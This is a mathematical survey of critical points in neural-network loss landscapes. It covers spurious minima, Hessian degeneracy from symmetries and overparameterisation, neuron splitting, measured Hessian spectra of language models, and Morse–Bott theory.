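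Training finds type II minima. Their smallest eigenvalue at k = 6 is 0.0047, the same value that Safran and Shamir found at the spurious minimum their runs reached with six neurons. Stochastic gradient descent rarely reaches type A minima from the usual random starting weights (Xavier initialisation), and the reason is unknown. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, calculate that the average loss at such a start is at least 0.36k, far above the loss at either type, so starting below type A minima does not explain why training rarely reaches them.

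### Can flatness identify a good minimum?

A long-standing hypothesis holds that flat minima, where the loss curves only slightly, generalise better than sharp ones. The spectra above are evidence against any version of it that relies on the Hessian eigenvalues alone. As k grows, all but O(k) of the k² eigenvalues at the spurious minima approach those at the global minimum, with differences of O(1/√k). At type A minima, all of them do.

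A difference of order 1/√k is not negligible for a network of moderate size. At k = 20, the most common eigenvalue is 0.0345 at a type A minimum and 0.0908 at the global minimum. The largest eigenvalue is also slightly smaller at the type A minimum, and the eigenvalues sum to about 178 instead of 200. Choosing the flatter minimum by any of these measures would therefore select the bad minimum over the global one.

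The model does not test every form of the hypothesis. Its loss is an average over all possible inputs, so the training loss equals the loss on new data, and the spurious minima are worse on both. The hypothesis usually concerns minima that fit the training data about equally well. Arjevani and Field also leave open whether some measure of a basin's width other than the Hessian would separate good minima from bad.

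### How the index changes with size

With five neurons, the type A and type II critical points are saddles. Arjevani and Field found numerically that each has one distinct negative eigenvalue, −0.0058 with multiplicity 6 at type A and −0.0077 with multiplicity 3 at type II, so the indices are 6 and 3. With six neurons, the smallest eigenvalues are 0.0015 at type A and 0.0047 at type II, so both indices are 0.

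The index of a non-degenerate critical point can't change under a small perturbation, so each point must become degenerate somewhere between five and six neurons. To find out where, Arjevani and Field treat the number of neurons, k, as a real number. They can do this because a matrix with the symmetry of a type II point has only five distinct entries, whatever its size, and the gradient there has the same symmetry. The condition for a critical point therefore reduces to five equations in five unknowns. Since k appears in these equations as an ordinary number, one can follow the solution continuously from one whole number to the next. In a version of the model that also trains the output weights, the type II family turns from saddles into minima at about k = 5.71. Actual networks have a whole number of neurons, so none of them has this degenerate point.

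Extra neurons can reverse the change. Arjevani and Field prove that if the teacher still has d neurons and the network that imitates it has one more, the type A minima become non-degenerate saddles of index d − 1. With d = 20, the loss then curves downwards in 19 of 420 independent directions. As d grows, the negative eigenvalue approaches ¼ − (1 + √5)/4π ≈ −0.0075, with corrections of order 1/√d. Because this limit is so close to zero, it determines the eigenvalue's sign only for large d.

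Adding two neurons turns type II minima into non-degenerate saddles of index at least d − 2. With only one extra neuron, type II minima still occur, but only for d of at least 8, and their smallest Hessian eigenvalue falls to about 0.004 for large d. To prove the two-neuron result, Arjevani and Field examine only the block of the Hessian for the last two neurons, which has an eigenvalue of about −0.12 for large d. The full Hessian must have an eigenvalue at least as negative, because the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is its lowest curvature over all directions, and allowing more directions cannot raise that minimum.

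Adding neurons hardly changes the loss at these points. For large d, the first extra neuron lowers it by about a tenth and the second by almost nothing. Extra neurons therefore help by creating descent directions at points that were local minima.

When a minimum turns into a saddle, other critical points must be involved. In the earlier example x³ + tx, a minimum and a maximum merge and disappear. Here the symmetry forces many saddles to reach the minimum at once. In the simplest version, for permutations of an odd number d of objects, there are 2^(d−1) − 1 such saddles, or 63 for d = 7. As the saddles approach, the region from which gradient descent reaches the minimum shrinks. This fits experiments in which training rarely found type II minima with one extra neuron when d was small.

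### A saddle of index 12

Non-degenerate critical points can also be saddles with a large index, unlike the type A and type II points with index 0. *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in a smaller network, with four inputs and four neurons. As before, the output weights are fixed at one and the inputs are Gaussian, but the activation is softplus instead of ReLU. The loss also includes a small penalty on large weights, equal to 0.0025 times the fourth power of the length of the parameter vector.

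At one critical point, all sixteen weights equal 0.2635. This point is fully symmetric, since it stays the same under any renumbering of the neurons and any separate renumbering of the inputs. The sixteen directions split into four groups according to whether a change differs between neurons and whether it differs between inputs:

| Change of the weights | Eigenvalue | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
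| Same for all neurons and all inputs | 1.1472 | 1 |
| Differs between inputs only | 0.9486 | 3 |
| Differs between neurons only | −0.0452 | 3 |
| Differs between both | −0.1128 | 9 |

Changes that "differ" here sum to zero across the things they differ between. No eigenvalue is zero, so the critical point is non-degenerate, and its index is 3 + 9 = 12 out of 16. The eigenvalues would be nonzero even without the penalty. It raises each negative eigenvalue by only about 0.011, so they would be slightly more negative without it.

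Both positive eigenvalues correspond to directions that keep the four neurons identical, so the point is a local minimum among networks with identical neurons. All twelve downward directions make the neurons differ. If gradient descent starts with four identical neurons, they receive the same gradient and stay identical, so it can converge to this saddle. A small random difference between the neurons at the start is enough to let it escape.

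### What the examples depend on

These results concern particular critical points, so they do not show that either loss is a Morse function. The ReLU loss does not even have a gradient where a neuron's weights are all zero. But because the critical points studied are non-degenerate, they persist with the same index under small changes to the teacher, even changes that destroy the symmetry that made the calculation possible. The results depend more on four other conditions.

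The output weights are fixed. When Arjevani and Field train them too, d eigenvalues at the same minima vanish to leading order, because rescaling gives each neuron a flat direction. Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet the condition of fixed output weights because they train all their layers.

Another condition is that the network has no spare neurons. If it has more neurons than the teacher, two of them can split the output of one teacher neuron in any proportion. The global minima then form a connected set, and Arjevani and Field note that the Hessian is singular wherever it exists on that set. The extra neurons that turn symmetric spurious minima into saddles therefore also make the global minima degenerate. Practical networks are usually much larger than they need to be, so they fail this condition too.

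The loss here is an average over all inputs. On a finite data set, if the network has a single output, each example contributes curvature in only one direction at a minimum with zero loss. The 400-parameter network above would therefore need at least 400 examples for such a minimum to be non-degenerate. Overparameterised networks have fewer examples than parameters, so their zero-loss minima are degenerate. With a finite sample, the loss of a ReLU network is also again non-differentiable at some points.

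Finally, the symmetries are all permutations, which move a critical point to separate copies or leave it in place. Many architectures also have continuous symmetries. In a transformer, for instance, the attention scores depend on the query and key weight matrices only through their product, as in another of Liu's examples. One can then change both matrices gradually without changing the output, and a critical point generally moves with them.

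## Why are most critical points of large networks degenerate?

In large networks, critical points usually belong to continuous families, and every point of such a family is degenerate. Non-degenerate critical points are isolated, so a network has at most countably many of them. A curve contains uncountably many points, so even one curve of critical points is enough for the degenerate ones to outnumber the non-degenerate ones. Such curves arise from continuous symmetries, having more parameters than data, and redundant neurons.

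### Continuous symmetries

Suppose that a family of transformations g_s of the parameters, one for each real number s, leaves the loss unchanged, so that L(g_s(θ)) = L(θ) for every θ. Let g₀ be the transformation that changes nothing, and let D_s be the matrix of first derivatives of g_s at θ. The chain rule gives

∇L(θ) = D_sᵀ ∇L(g_s(θ)).

At a critical point p the left-hand side is zero. Each g_s has an inverse, so D_s is invertible, and the gradient at g_s(p) must be zero too. The family therefore carries p along a curve of critical points. Differentiating ∇L(g_s(p)) = 0 with respect to s, at s = 0, gives

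Hv = 0,

where v is the velocity with which the curve leaves p. The Hessian thus has a zero eigenvalue, unless v is zero because the family leaves p where it is. Both cases occur in the two-weight network. Multiplying a by eˢ and dividing b by eˢ preserves the product ab, and the velocity is (a, −b). On the curve of minima this is the flat direction. At the origin it is zero, which is how the saddle there can be non-degenerate.

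In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by eˢ and its outgoing weights by e⁻ˢ is a symmetry of this kind, because max(0, au) = a max(0, u) for positive a. The directions given by these rescalings are linearly independent if a chain of nonzero weights connects every hidden neuron to an input or output. A combination of them with coefficient cᵢ for each neuron i changes the weight wᵢⱼ from neuron i to neuron j at the rate (cⱼ − cᵢ)wᵢⱼ, where the network's inputs and outputs have coefficient zero. If the combination changes no weight, neurons joined by a nonzero weight have equal coefficients, so all the coefficients are zero. A network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each therefore normally has at least 200 zero Hessian eigenvalues at any critical point where the Hessian exists.

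Linear networks have more symmetries. Take a network BAx with r hidden units, where A is the matrix of the first layer and B that of the second. Replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every invertible r × r matrix G. If G = e^{sM}, the velocity is (MA, −BM). The matrix M has r² entries, but the point stays still if MA and BM are both zero, and such matrices form a space of dimension (r − rank A)(r − rank B). The Hessian at a critical point therefore has at least

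r² − (r − rank A)(r − rank B)

zero eigenvalues. With ten hidden units, that is 100 if either matrix has rank 10, and none at the origin, where both ranks are zero.

### More parameters than data

Let the network have d parameters and b outputs, and let the loss be half the sum of its squared errors on n examples. The data then contain bn target values. J denotes the matrix of first derivatives of the bn outputs with respect to the d parameters. If the network fits the data exactly, the part of the Hessian that contains the errors vanishes, as on the two-weight network's curve of minima, and

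H = JᵀJ.

J has only bn rows, so H has rank at most bn and at least d − bn zero eigenvalues. For example, if a network with 1,000,000 parameters and 10 outputs fits 10,000 examples exactly, J has 100,000 rows and at least 900,000 of the Hessian's eigenvalues (90%) are zero.

Zero eigenvalues alone don't prove that other minima are nearby, as x² + y⁴ showed. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) restates an earlier theorem that does. If the activation function is smooth and the network is overparameterised, then, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the parameter settings with zero loss form a smooth manifold of dimension d − bn. In the example, each minimum lies in a 900,000-dimensional surface of minima.

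By Sard's theorem, for almost every choice of targets, J has full rank bn at every parameter setting that fits them, so a small change to the targets is enough. By the implicit function theorem, bn of the parameters are then locally functions of the other d − bn, which can vary freely. The change is sometimes necessary, as in the two-weight network with target 0, whose minima fill two crossing axes instead of a smooth curve.

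The manifold is empty if no parameter setting fits the data. Cooper shows that it is not empty when the last hidden layer has more neurons than there are examples, and expects much narrower networks to suffice.

The d − bn dimensions already include the directions of symmetries, because moving along them leaves the outputs unchanged and J therefore maps them to zero.

The same count shows that, with squared loss, no local minimum can meet all the conditions of an earlier theorem about wide networks. In *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Hein (2017) studied networks with a hidden layer of at least n − 1 neurons. They proved that every non-degenerate local minimum is global if the weight matrices more than one step above that layer have full column rank. This rank condition forces the layer after the wide one to have at least b neurons, so there are at least bn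 weights and biases between the two layers, and the layers below bring the total above bn. The proof shows that the minima in question have zero error, so with squared loss their Hessians are singular and the minima are degenerate.

Nguyen and Hein also infer from the theorem on random linear tilts that exactly degenerate points might be rare. But unlike a tilt, a small change to the data moves the manifold of minima without breaking it up.

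### Splitting a neuron

Redundant neurons produce degenerate critical points even where the network fits its data badly. Consider one hidden layer, with output

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x),

where σ is any smooth activation function. Let rᵢ be the error on example i. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient has the components

∂L/∂a_k = Σᵢ rᵢσ(w_k·xᵢ) and ∂L/∂w_k = a_k Σᵢ rᵢσ′(w_k·xᵢ)xᵢ.

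At a critical point, one neuron with input weights w and output weight a can be replaced by two neurons that both have input weights w, one with output weight αa and the other with (1 − α)a. Together they contribute what the original neuron did, so the errors don't change. The derivative with respect to each new output weight is the same sum as before, which was zero. The derivatives with respect to the new input weights are α and 1 − α times the old ones, which were also zero. The wider network therefore has a critical point for every real α, and these points form a straight line.

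Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches*, trace this idea back to Fukumizu and Amari (2000). They illustrate it with a two-input network whose activation function is σ(u) = eᵘ, using four examples. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have target 1, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) have target 0. With a single neuron, the output weight a = 1 and input weights w = (−log 3, 0) give a critical point. The outputs are ⅓, 1, ⅓ and ⅓, so the errors are −⅔, 0, ⅓ and ⅓. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, the three Hessian eigenvalues are about 0.21, 1.18 and 4.83. They are all positive, so the point is an isolated, non-degenerate local minimum.

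Splitting the neuron gives a network with six parameters and a line of critical points. To find their types, move the two copies' input weights in opposite directions, by (1 − α)u and −αu, which leaves the output unchanged to first order. With half the squared error as the loss, the second derivative along this path is

α(1 − α) uᵀGu, where G = a Σᵢ rᵢσ″(w·xᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The factor α(1 − α) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. In the example, G has the diagonal entries 0 and 2/9 and is zero elsewhere, so the type of critical point changes along the line:

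| Output weights of the two copies | Negative eigenvalues | Zero eigenvalues | Positive eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0 | 2 | 4 | local minimum |
| One is zero | 0 | 3 | 3 | non-strict saddle |
| One is negative | 1 | 2 | 3 | strict saddle |

All these points have the same output and the same loss, ⅔. The points in the first row are minima because, with these errors, Σᵢ rᵢe^{w·xᵢ} is nonnegative for every w, so no combination of neurons with positive output weights can lower the loss. One zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line. Another comes from the zero entry of G, which is specific to these data. If the two neurons have different input weights, (s₁, 0) and (s₂, 0), all four outputs stay the same and the gradient stays zero as long as a₁ + a₂ = 1 and a₁e^{s₁} + a₂e^{s₂} = ⅓. The line is therefore part of a two-dimensional surface of critical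 points.

The middle row is an example of a general result by Zhang, Zhang and Luo. If the loss is not zero, every critical point where some neuron has output weight zero is a saddle. Changing that neuron's input weights doesn't affect the network's output, but some arbitrarily small change to them makes the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output weight nonzero. The loss then falls when the output weight moves in one direction and rises when it moves in the other.

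### The embedding principle

Splitting also produces degenerate critical points in deeper networks. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2021) proves that every critical point of a fully connected network reappears, with the same output function, in every wider network of the same depth. If the wider network has K more neurons, the point becomes a K-dimensional flat set of critical points, provided that every layer has at least one nonzero output weight. The proof does not depend on the number of training examples, so it also applies to networks that are not overparameterised.

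Widening a network in this way also never reduces the number of negative, zero or positive eigenvalues of the Hessian at a critical point. For one hidden layer, this follows from the calculation above. In suitable coordinates, the Hessian after a split consists of the old Hessian, a zero for the new line and the block α(1 − α)G. A linear change of coordinates can alter the sizes of the eigenvalues, but not how many are negative, zero or positive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Embedding Principle*.

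A minimum can thus become a strict saddle in a wider network, but a strict saddle can't become a minimum. If G has eigenvalues of both signs, every split with α other than 0 or 1 creates a downhill direction.

The dimension of the sets of critical points grows faster in deep networks, because the weights between added neurons in adjacent layers provide more free parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues roughly estimate this dimension as the number of added neurons plus, for each pair of adjacent layers, the product of the numbers added to them. Adding ten neurons to each of two adjacent hidden layers gives 20 + 100 = 120 dimensions.

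The predicted zero eigenvalues appear in experiments with small networks. The 2021 paper reports training a two-neuron tanh network until the absolute values of its gradient components summed to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. All its Hessian eigenvalues were positive. Splitting one neuron into two and then three equal parts added one zero eigenvalue each time, and the number of clearly negative eigenvalues rose from 0 to 1 to 2. For a two-neuron network trained on Iris, a standard data set of flower measurements, that number rose from 3 to 5 to 7.

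Large networks seem to pass near such points during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 400-neuron ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and examined it when the loss had almost stopped falling. Apart from those with very small weights, the neurons fell into 58 groups, with nearly parallel input weights within each group. Replacing each group with one neuron and training briefly gave a 58-neuron network that stalled at the same loss. The two networks agreed on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. This is good evidence that the large network was near a critical point inherited from a much smaller one, although a slow decrease in the loss does not prove that the gradient vanishes nearby.

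Splitting does not produce every critical point with a given output. One can also add a neuron with output weight zero, but its input weights w must satisfy Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ) = 0 so that the derivative with respect to its output weight is zero. In the four-example network, this allows w = (t, 0) for any number t. In general, the permitted weights depend on the data. *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) separates these data-dependent points from those that remain critical for every data set that makes the narrower network's point critical. For one hidden layer and one output, it shows that each data-dependent point either has zero loss or is a saddle. It also shows that in networks with three or more hidden layers, the known ways of embedding a smaller network do not produce every critical point that is independent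 of the data.

### Are all critical points degenerate in very wide networks?

Cooper's strongest results are for networks in which every hidden layer has more neurons than there are examples. With squared loss, no local minimum of such a network is isolated, whether or not it is global. For non-global minima, this follows from a theorem of Li, Ding and Sun that every neighbourhood of such a minimum contains other points with the same loss.

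Cooper also gives a lower bound on the number of zero eigenvalues. Hold every layer except the last one fixed, and the loss becomes a quadratic function of the last layer's parameters. If the last hidden layer has m neurons, there are (m + 1)b of these parameters, counting biases. The n examples constrain at most nb combinations of them, which leaves at least

(m + 1 − n)b

directions in which the output on the training data stays the same. With 1,000 neurons, 100 examples and 10 outputs, that is 9,010 directions. Cooper concludes that the Hessian has at least this many zero eigenvalues at every critical point.

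That conclusion holds at minima and maxima, but not at all saddles. In the argument, the Hessian has a block of zeros, so the curvature uᵀHu is zero for every direction u in the block. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so zero curvature along u implies Hu = 0. At a saddle, positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. For example, the two-weight network's Hessian at the origin has zeros on its diagonal, but its eigenvalues are −1 and 1.

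Whether very wide networks can have isolated saddles was a question that Cooper left open. They can, and without biases there is a simple example at any width. Take m tanh neurons and one example, with input 1 and target 1, so that the loss is

(a₁ tanh w₁ + … + a_m tanh w_m − 1)².

Near the origin this is approximately 1 − 2(a₁w₁ + … + a_mw_m). The Hessian's only nonzero entries are the −2s that pair each aⱼ with its own wⱼ, so half its eigenvalues are −2 and half are 2. The origin is therefore an isolated, non-degenerate saddle of index m for every m.

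Cooper's networks have biases, and an output bias would remove the single error in this example. With two outputs and four examples, however, isolated saddles occur in networks with biases too:

| Input x | tanh x | Target for output 1 | Target for output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.099 | −0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.424 | −0.4 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.424 | 0.4 | −1 | −2 |
| 1.099 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Give each of m hidden tanh neurons the input weight 1 and bias 0, and set all output weights and output biases to zero. Each column of targets adds up to zero, both as it stands and after multiplication by tanh x, so the gradient is zero. (The inputs in the table are rounded, while the values of tanh x are exact.)

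To check for flat directions, suppose that Hv = 0, with half the squared error as the loss. For each hidden neuron, the Hessian entries that link its output weights to its input weight and bias are

```
              input weight    bias
output 1            0         0.96
output 2          0.63         0
```

This matrix is invertible, so the Hessian rows for the input weights and hidden biases imply that the output-weight components of v are zero. The rows for the output biases imply that the output-bias components are zero, and the rows for the output weights then imply the same for the input-weight and hidden-bias components. So v is zero, and the saddle is non-degenerate, with index 2m. With five hidden neurons, the proposed bound would require four zero eigenvalues, but the Hessian has none.

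Isolated saddles are thus possible at any width, but these examples have many downhill directions. By contrast, Cooper found that deep networks have large sets of critical points at which all but one of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero.

### What do measured spectra show?

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. But one can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector without building the matrix. The Lanczos method starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, and builds a small matrix from the results. Each eigenvalue of the small matrix represents a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues and has a weight that estimates the group's size.

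The most detailed measurement for a language model comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters (168 million with embeddings) on 3 billion tokens, then ran 1,200 Lanczos steps with the loss averaged over 10 million tokens. Storing the vectors for one checkpoint took about 750 gigabytes.

In runs with small and medium batches, the group of largest eigenvalues was about as numerous as the 8,192 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the layer that turns the model's internal signals into token scores. The long tail after this group followed a power law, with the i-th largest eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^(−0.65). On such a curve, eigenvalue number 10,000,000 is only about 4.5 times smaller than number 1,000,000. The part of the tail that the method resolves has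 no gap between small eigenvalues and zeros, so there is no natural cutoff for counting eigenvalues as zero. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues.

This model is not overparameterised in the sense used above, so its parameter count does not imply any zero eigenvalues. The measurement used 10 million tokens, each with a score for every vocabulary entry, or about 80 billion output values for 168 million parameters. The architecture's symmetries still produce zero eigenvalues. In a standard attention head, the value and output matrices act only through their product, as in a two-layer linear network. With 192 heads of dimension 64, this gives 192 × 64² = 786,432 flat directions at a typical critical point, or about 0.5% of the parameters. For language models, then, symmetry and redundant neurons explain exact degeneracy better than an excess of parameters does.

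Measurements of larger models have much lower resolution. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) used 10 Lanczos steps and Wikipedia text from the WikiText-2 dataset to estimate the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They found very large negative eigenvalues. There is no reason to expect the model to be at a critical point of its loss on text chosen after training, so these eigenvalues do not give the Morse index of a critical point. *HessFormer* (2025) reports a spectrum for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This estimate was also limited to 10 steps, because rounding errors produced spurious copies of eigenvalues.

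### Why measurements can't establish an exact zero

Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. That is roughly one part in 1.5 million for 1,200 steps, but only one part in 100 for 10 steps. Any eigenvalue smaller in magnitude could be zero, slightly positive or slightly negative.

The products themselves also contain errors. Granziol and Juarev approximate Hv from the gradients at two nearby points:

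Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if ε is too small, rounding errors dominate. With the best choice of ε, the estimated typical error is about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format bfloat16. If a computed symmetric matrix differs from the true one by at most δ, each eigenvalue can be wrong by up to δ. The sign of an eigenvalue computed as 10⁻⁶ is therefore unknown if the error could be 10⁻⁵. A computation with a small enough error can prove that an eigenvalue is not zero, but proving that it is exactly zero requires an argument such as a symmetry or a bound on the rank.

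Conversely, an eigenvalue that is exactly zero at a critical point is usually nonzero close by. In the two-weight network, the eigenvalue across the line a = b is 1 − s, where s = ab. It is 0 at the minimum, 0.001 at s = 0.999 and −0.001 at s = 1.001. A training run that stops slightly beyond the minimum therefore has a negative eigenvalue, although there is no saddle nearby. The same happens with any ReLU neuron. Differentiating the symmetry condition at a point that is not critical shows that Hv has the same length as the part of the gradient belonging to that neuron's weights and bias, so the direction v is exactly flat only where this part of the gradient is zero.

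Trained networks are seldom at a critical point. Meterez and colleagues measured how the gradient at their final checkpoint was distributed among the Hessian's eigenvectors, which requires a nonzero gradient. One reason training doesn't settle at a critical point is that large models train on a small batch of examples at a time. Suppose two examples have losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². Their average has its minimum at θ = 0, but the individual gradients there are −1 and 1, so a method that uses one example at a time keeps changing θ. Such a method stays at a critical point only if every example's gradient is zero there, as at a minimum with zero squared error.

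Some losses have no critical point. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct token. In the simplest case, with two possible tokens and one parameter θ, this loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)). As θ grows, the loss keeps falling, and its gradient and second derivative approach zero but never reach it. The curvature can therefore be arbitrarily small even though the function has no critical point.

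## How are critical points classified when they form continuous sets?

Morse–Bott theory, introduced by Raoul Bott in 1954, extends the Morse index to critical manifolds, which are smooth curves, surfaces or higher-dimensional sets made up entirely of critical points. Directions along such a manifold are flat, so the theory requires nonzero curvature only in the other directions. This classifies many of the degenerate critical points of neural networks, but it fails where critical manifolds cross and where the loss is flat in more directions than the manifold has dimensions.

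### Non-degenerate critical manifolds

The earlier calculation that gave Hv = 0 for symmetries works for any smooth curve of critical points, because it only requires the gradient to be zero along the curve. So every direction tangent to a critical manifold lies in the kernel of the Hessian, the set of vectors that the Hessian sends to zero. If the manifold has dimension m, the Hessian's nullity is at least m at every point on it.

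The manifold is non-degenerate if the nullity is exactly m at each of its points, so the kernel contains only the tangent directions. A function is Morse–Bott if every connected piece of its critical set is a non-degenerate manifold. A single point is a manifold of dimension 0, so every Morse function is also Morse–Bott. Of the four functions with eigenvalues 2 and 0 in the earlier table, only x² is Morse–Bott. The other three each have a single critical point, which has dimension 0 but nullity 1.

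Near a point p of a non-degenerate critical manifold, the Morse–Bott lemma provides coordinates x₁, …, x_m along the manifold and y₁, …, y_{d−m} across it, in which

L = L(p) − y₁² − … − y_s² + y_{s+1}² + … + y_{d−m}².

Here s is the index, and the coordinates x do not appear. The index is constant on a connected manifold, because the eigenvalues vary continuously and the d − m nonzero ones never pass through zero. If s = 0, all the points are local minima with the same loss. If s = d − m, they are local maxima, and for any s in between they are saddles. The index and nullity together thus determine the type of point, as the index alone does at a non-degenerate critical point. Every saddle of a Morse–Bott function is strict, since a critical point without negative eigenvalues must be a local minimum.

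The Hessian at a single point is not enough to confirm that the condition holds. In the plane, x² and x² + y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin but critical sets of different dimensions, so one also has to know the dimension of the critical set, for example from a symmetry.

Whole manifolds of critical points can also be isolated. Luo and colleagues prove that a tube around a non-degenerate critical manifold contains no other critical points, provided that the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero and the Hessian doesn't change too fast. The argument for the radius 2m/K works here too. Let μ be the smallest absolute value of the nonzero eigenvalues on the manifold. If p is a critical point off the manifold and q is the nearest point on it, the displacement v from q to p is perpendicular to the manifold, so |Hv| ≥ μ|v|, where H is the Hessian at q. The rest of the argument then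 gives |v| ≥ 2μ/K.

In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)²/2, the only flat direction at each point of the curve ab = 1 is tangent to the curve, so the curve is non-degenerate. Its index is 0, so its points are minima, which the ordinary second-order test could not show. On the branch where a is positive, the coordinates x = log a and y = (ab − 1)/√2 turn the loss into y². The critical set consists of two such branches and the isolated saddle at the origin, so the loss is Morse–Bott but not Morse.

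Unlike an isolated non-degenerate critical point, a continuous set of critical points can disappear under a small change to the loss. As shown earlier, adding any nonzero multiple of a to this loss removes the entire curve of minima.

### Training near a manifold of minima

Gradient descent converges to a non-degenerate manifold of minima about as well as it does to an isolated minimum. The reason is an inequality named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. If L* is the loss on the manifold, the inequality is

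|∇L|² ≥ 2μ(L − L*)

for some positive μ and all points close enough to the manifold. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at the rate |∇L|². The excess L − L* therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). With ordinary steps η no larger than the inverse of the largest curvature, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ημ. This is linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step.

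Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, compared this inequality with three other conditions near a set of minima:

| Condition | Requirement near the minima |
|---|---|
| Morse–Bott | the minima form a manifold, and the nonzero eigenvalues on it are at least μ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | the squared gradient is at least 2μ(L − L*) |
| Error bound | the gradient is at least μ times the distance to the minima |
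| Quadratic growth | L − L* is at least ½μ times the squared distance |

For a function with continuous second derivatives, they found the four conditions equivalent. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (2025) adds that passing from one to another can worsen the constant μ or shrink the neighbourhood. Because of the equivalence, a bound on the gradient implies that the minima form a smooth manifold, even though the bound doesn't explicitly describe their geometry. If the minima fail the Morse–Bott condition, no such bound can hold around them.

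In the two-weight network, the squared gradient norm is exactly 2(a² + b²)L, so μ is close to a² + b² near any point of the curve. Near (1, 1), a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the error ab − 1 by about 0.8 at each step and the loss by about 0.64. Near (10, 0.1), the curvature is about 100, and the same learning rate makes training diverge. Gradient descent therefore converges linearly near every point of the curve if the steps are small enough, but the rate and the largest step size that works depend on the point.

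### An attention model with two kinds of minima

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, used the Morse–Bott condition to analyse attention, the part of a transformer that computes weighted averages over its input. Their model has a single attention head, which receives labelled examples of two classes and must classify a new point x. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, and the two clouds have different centres but the same shape. With infinitely many examples, the head's score for x is

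w·x + b + rσ(s₀ + s·x),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid, s₀ depends only on how common each class is, and the attention weights determine w, b, r and s. The best possible score for this problem is linear, w*·x + b*. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which does have a minimum here because the classes overlap.

The sigmoid is therefore unnecessary, and there are two ways to remove its effect. If r = 0, the sigmoid term vanishes and s can take any value. If s = 0, the sigmoid is a constant that b can absorb, so r can take any value. Each case gives a continuous family of global minima. Gabet and colleagues prove that every other critical point in the attention weights is a strict saddle, unless the two class centres are exact opposites.

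Where r = 0 and s is not zero, the Hessian's kernel contains only the tangent directions of the family, so the Morse–Bott condition holds. In this case, gradient flow that starts close enough converges exponentially to an optimal classifier.

Where s = 0 and r is not zero, the condition fails. A small change in s alters the score by about rσ′(s₀) s·x, which is linear in x, so a change in w can cancel it. If x has D components, this adds D flat directions that lead away from the family. The remaining change in the score is quadratic in s, and the loss grows as the square of that change, so only as the fourth power of s. (If the classes are equally common, σ″(s₀) is zero and the loss grows as the sixth power.) In Gabet and colleagues' simulations, gradient descent converged markedly more slowly to this family than to the other, although they note that the extra flat directions do not by themselves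 determine the rate.

The exponential convergence is only local. The loss can also approach its optimum while the parameters grow without limit, so training from an arbitrary starting point may not converge even when there are no bad minima.

### Searching for saddles on a manifold

Gradient descent moves away from saddles, so finding one takes a different method. High-index saddle dynamics climbs in some directions and descends in the others. To search for a saddle of index k, it computes the unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v_k that belong to the k smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at the current point, and takes the step

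θ → θ − β(I − 2v₁v₁ᵀ − … − 2v_kv_kᵀ)∇L(θ),

where β is the step size and I the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets reverses the part of the gradient that lies along v₁, …, v_k and leaves the rest unchanged. With k = 0 this is gradient descent. Near the two-weight network's saddle at the origin, the step with k = 1 multiplies both weights by about 1 − β, so the search converges to the saddle.

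Luo and colleagues prove that every k from s to s + m works near a non-degenerate manifold of saddles with index s and nullity m. In the normal form, the gradient is −2yᵢ in the s downhill directions, 2yᵢ in the uphill ones and zero in the m flat directions along the manifold. Reversing the s downhill components makes the step multiply every yᵢ by 1 − 2β. Reversing some of the flat components as well has no effect, because they are zero. If k is less than s, at least one downhill direction remains unreversed and its coordinate grows by a factor of 1 + 2β per step. If k exceeds s + m, at least one uphill direction is reversed and its coordinate grows by the same factor.

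In the original coordinates, the gradient's flat components are not exactly zero, but at a distance r from the manifold they are at most of order r², while the rest of the gradient is of order r. Their effect therefore vanishes as the search approaches the manifold. If the search starts close enough and the eigenvectors are accurate, the distance eventually shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + μβ per step.

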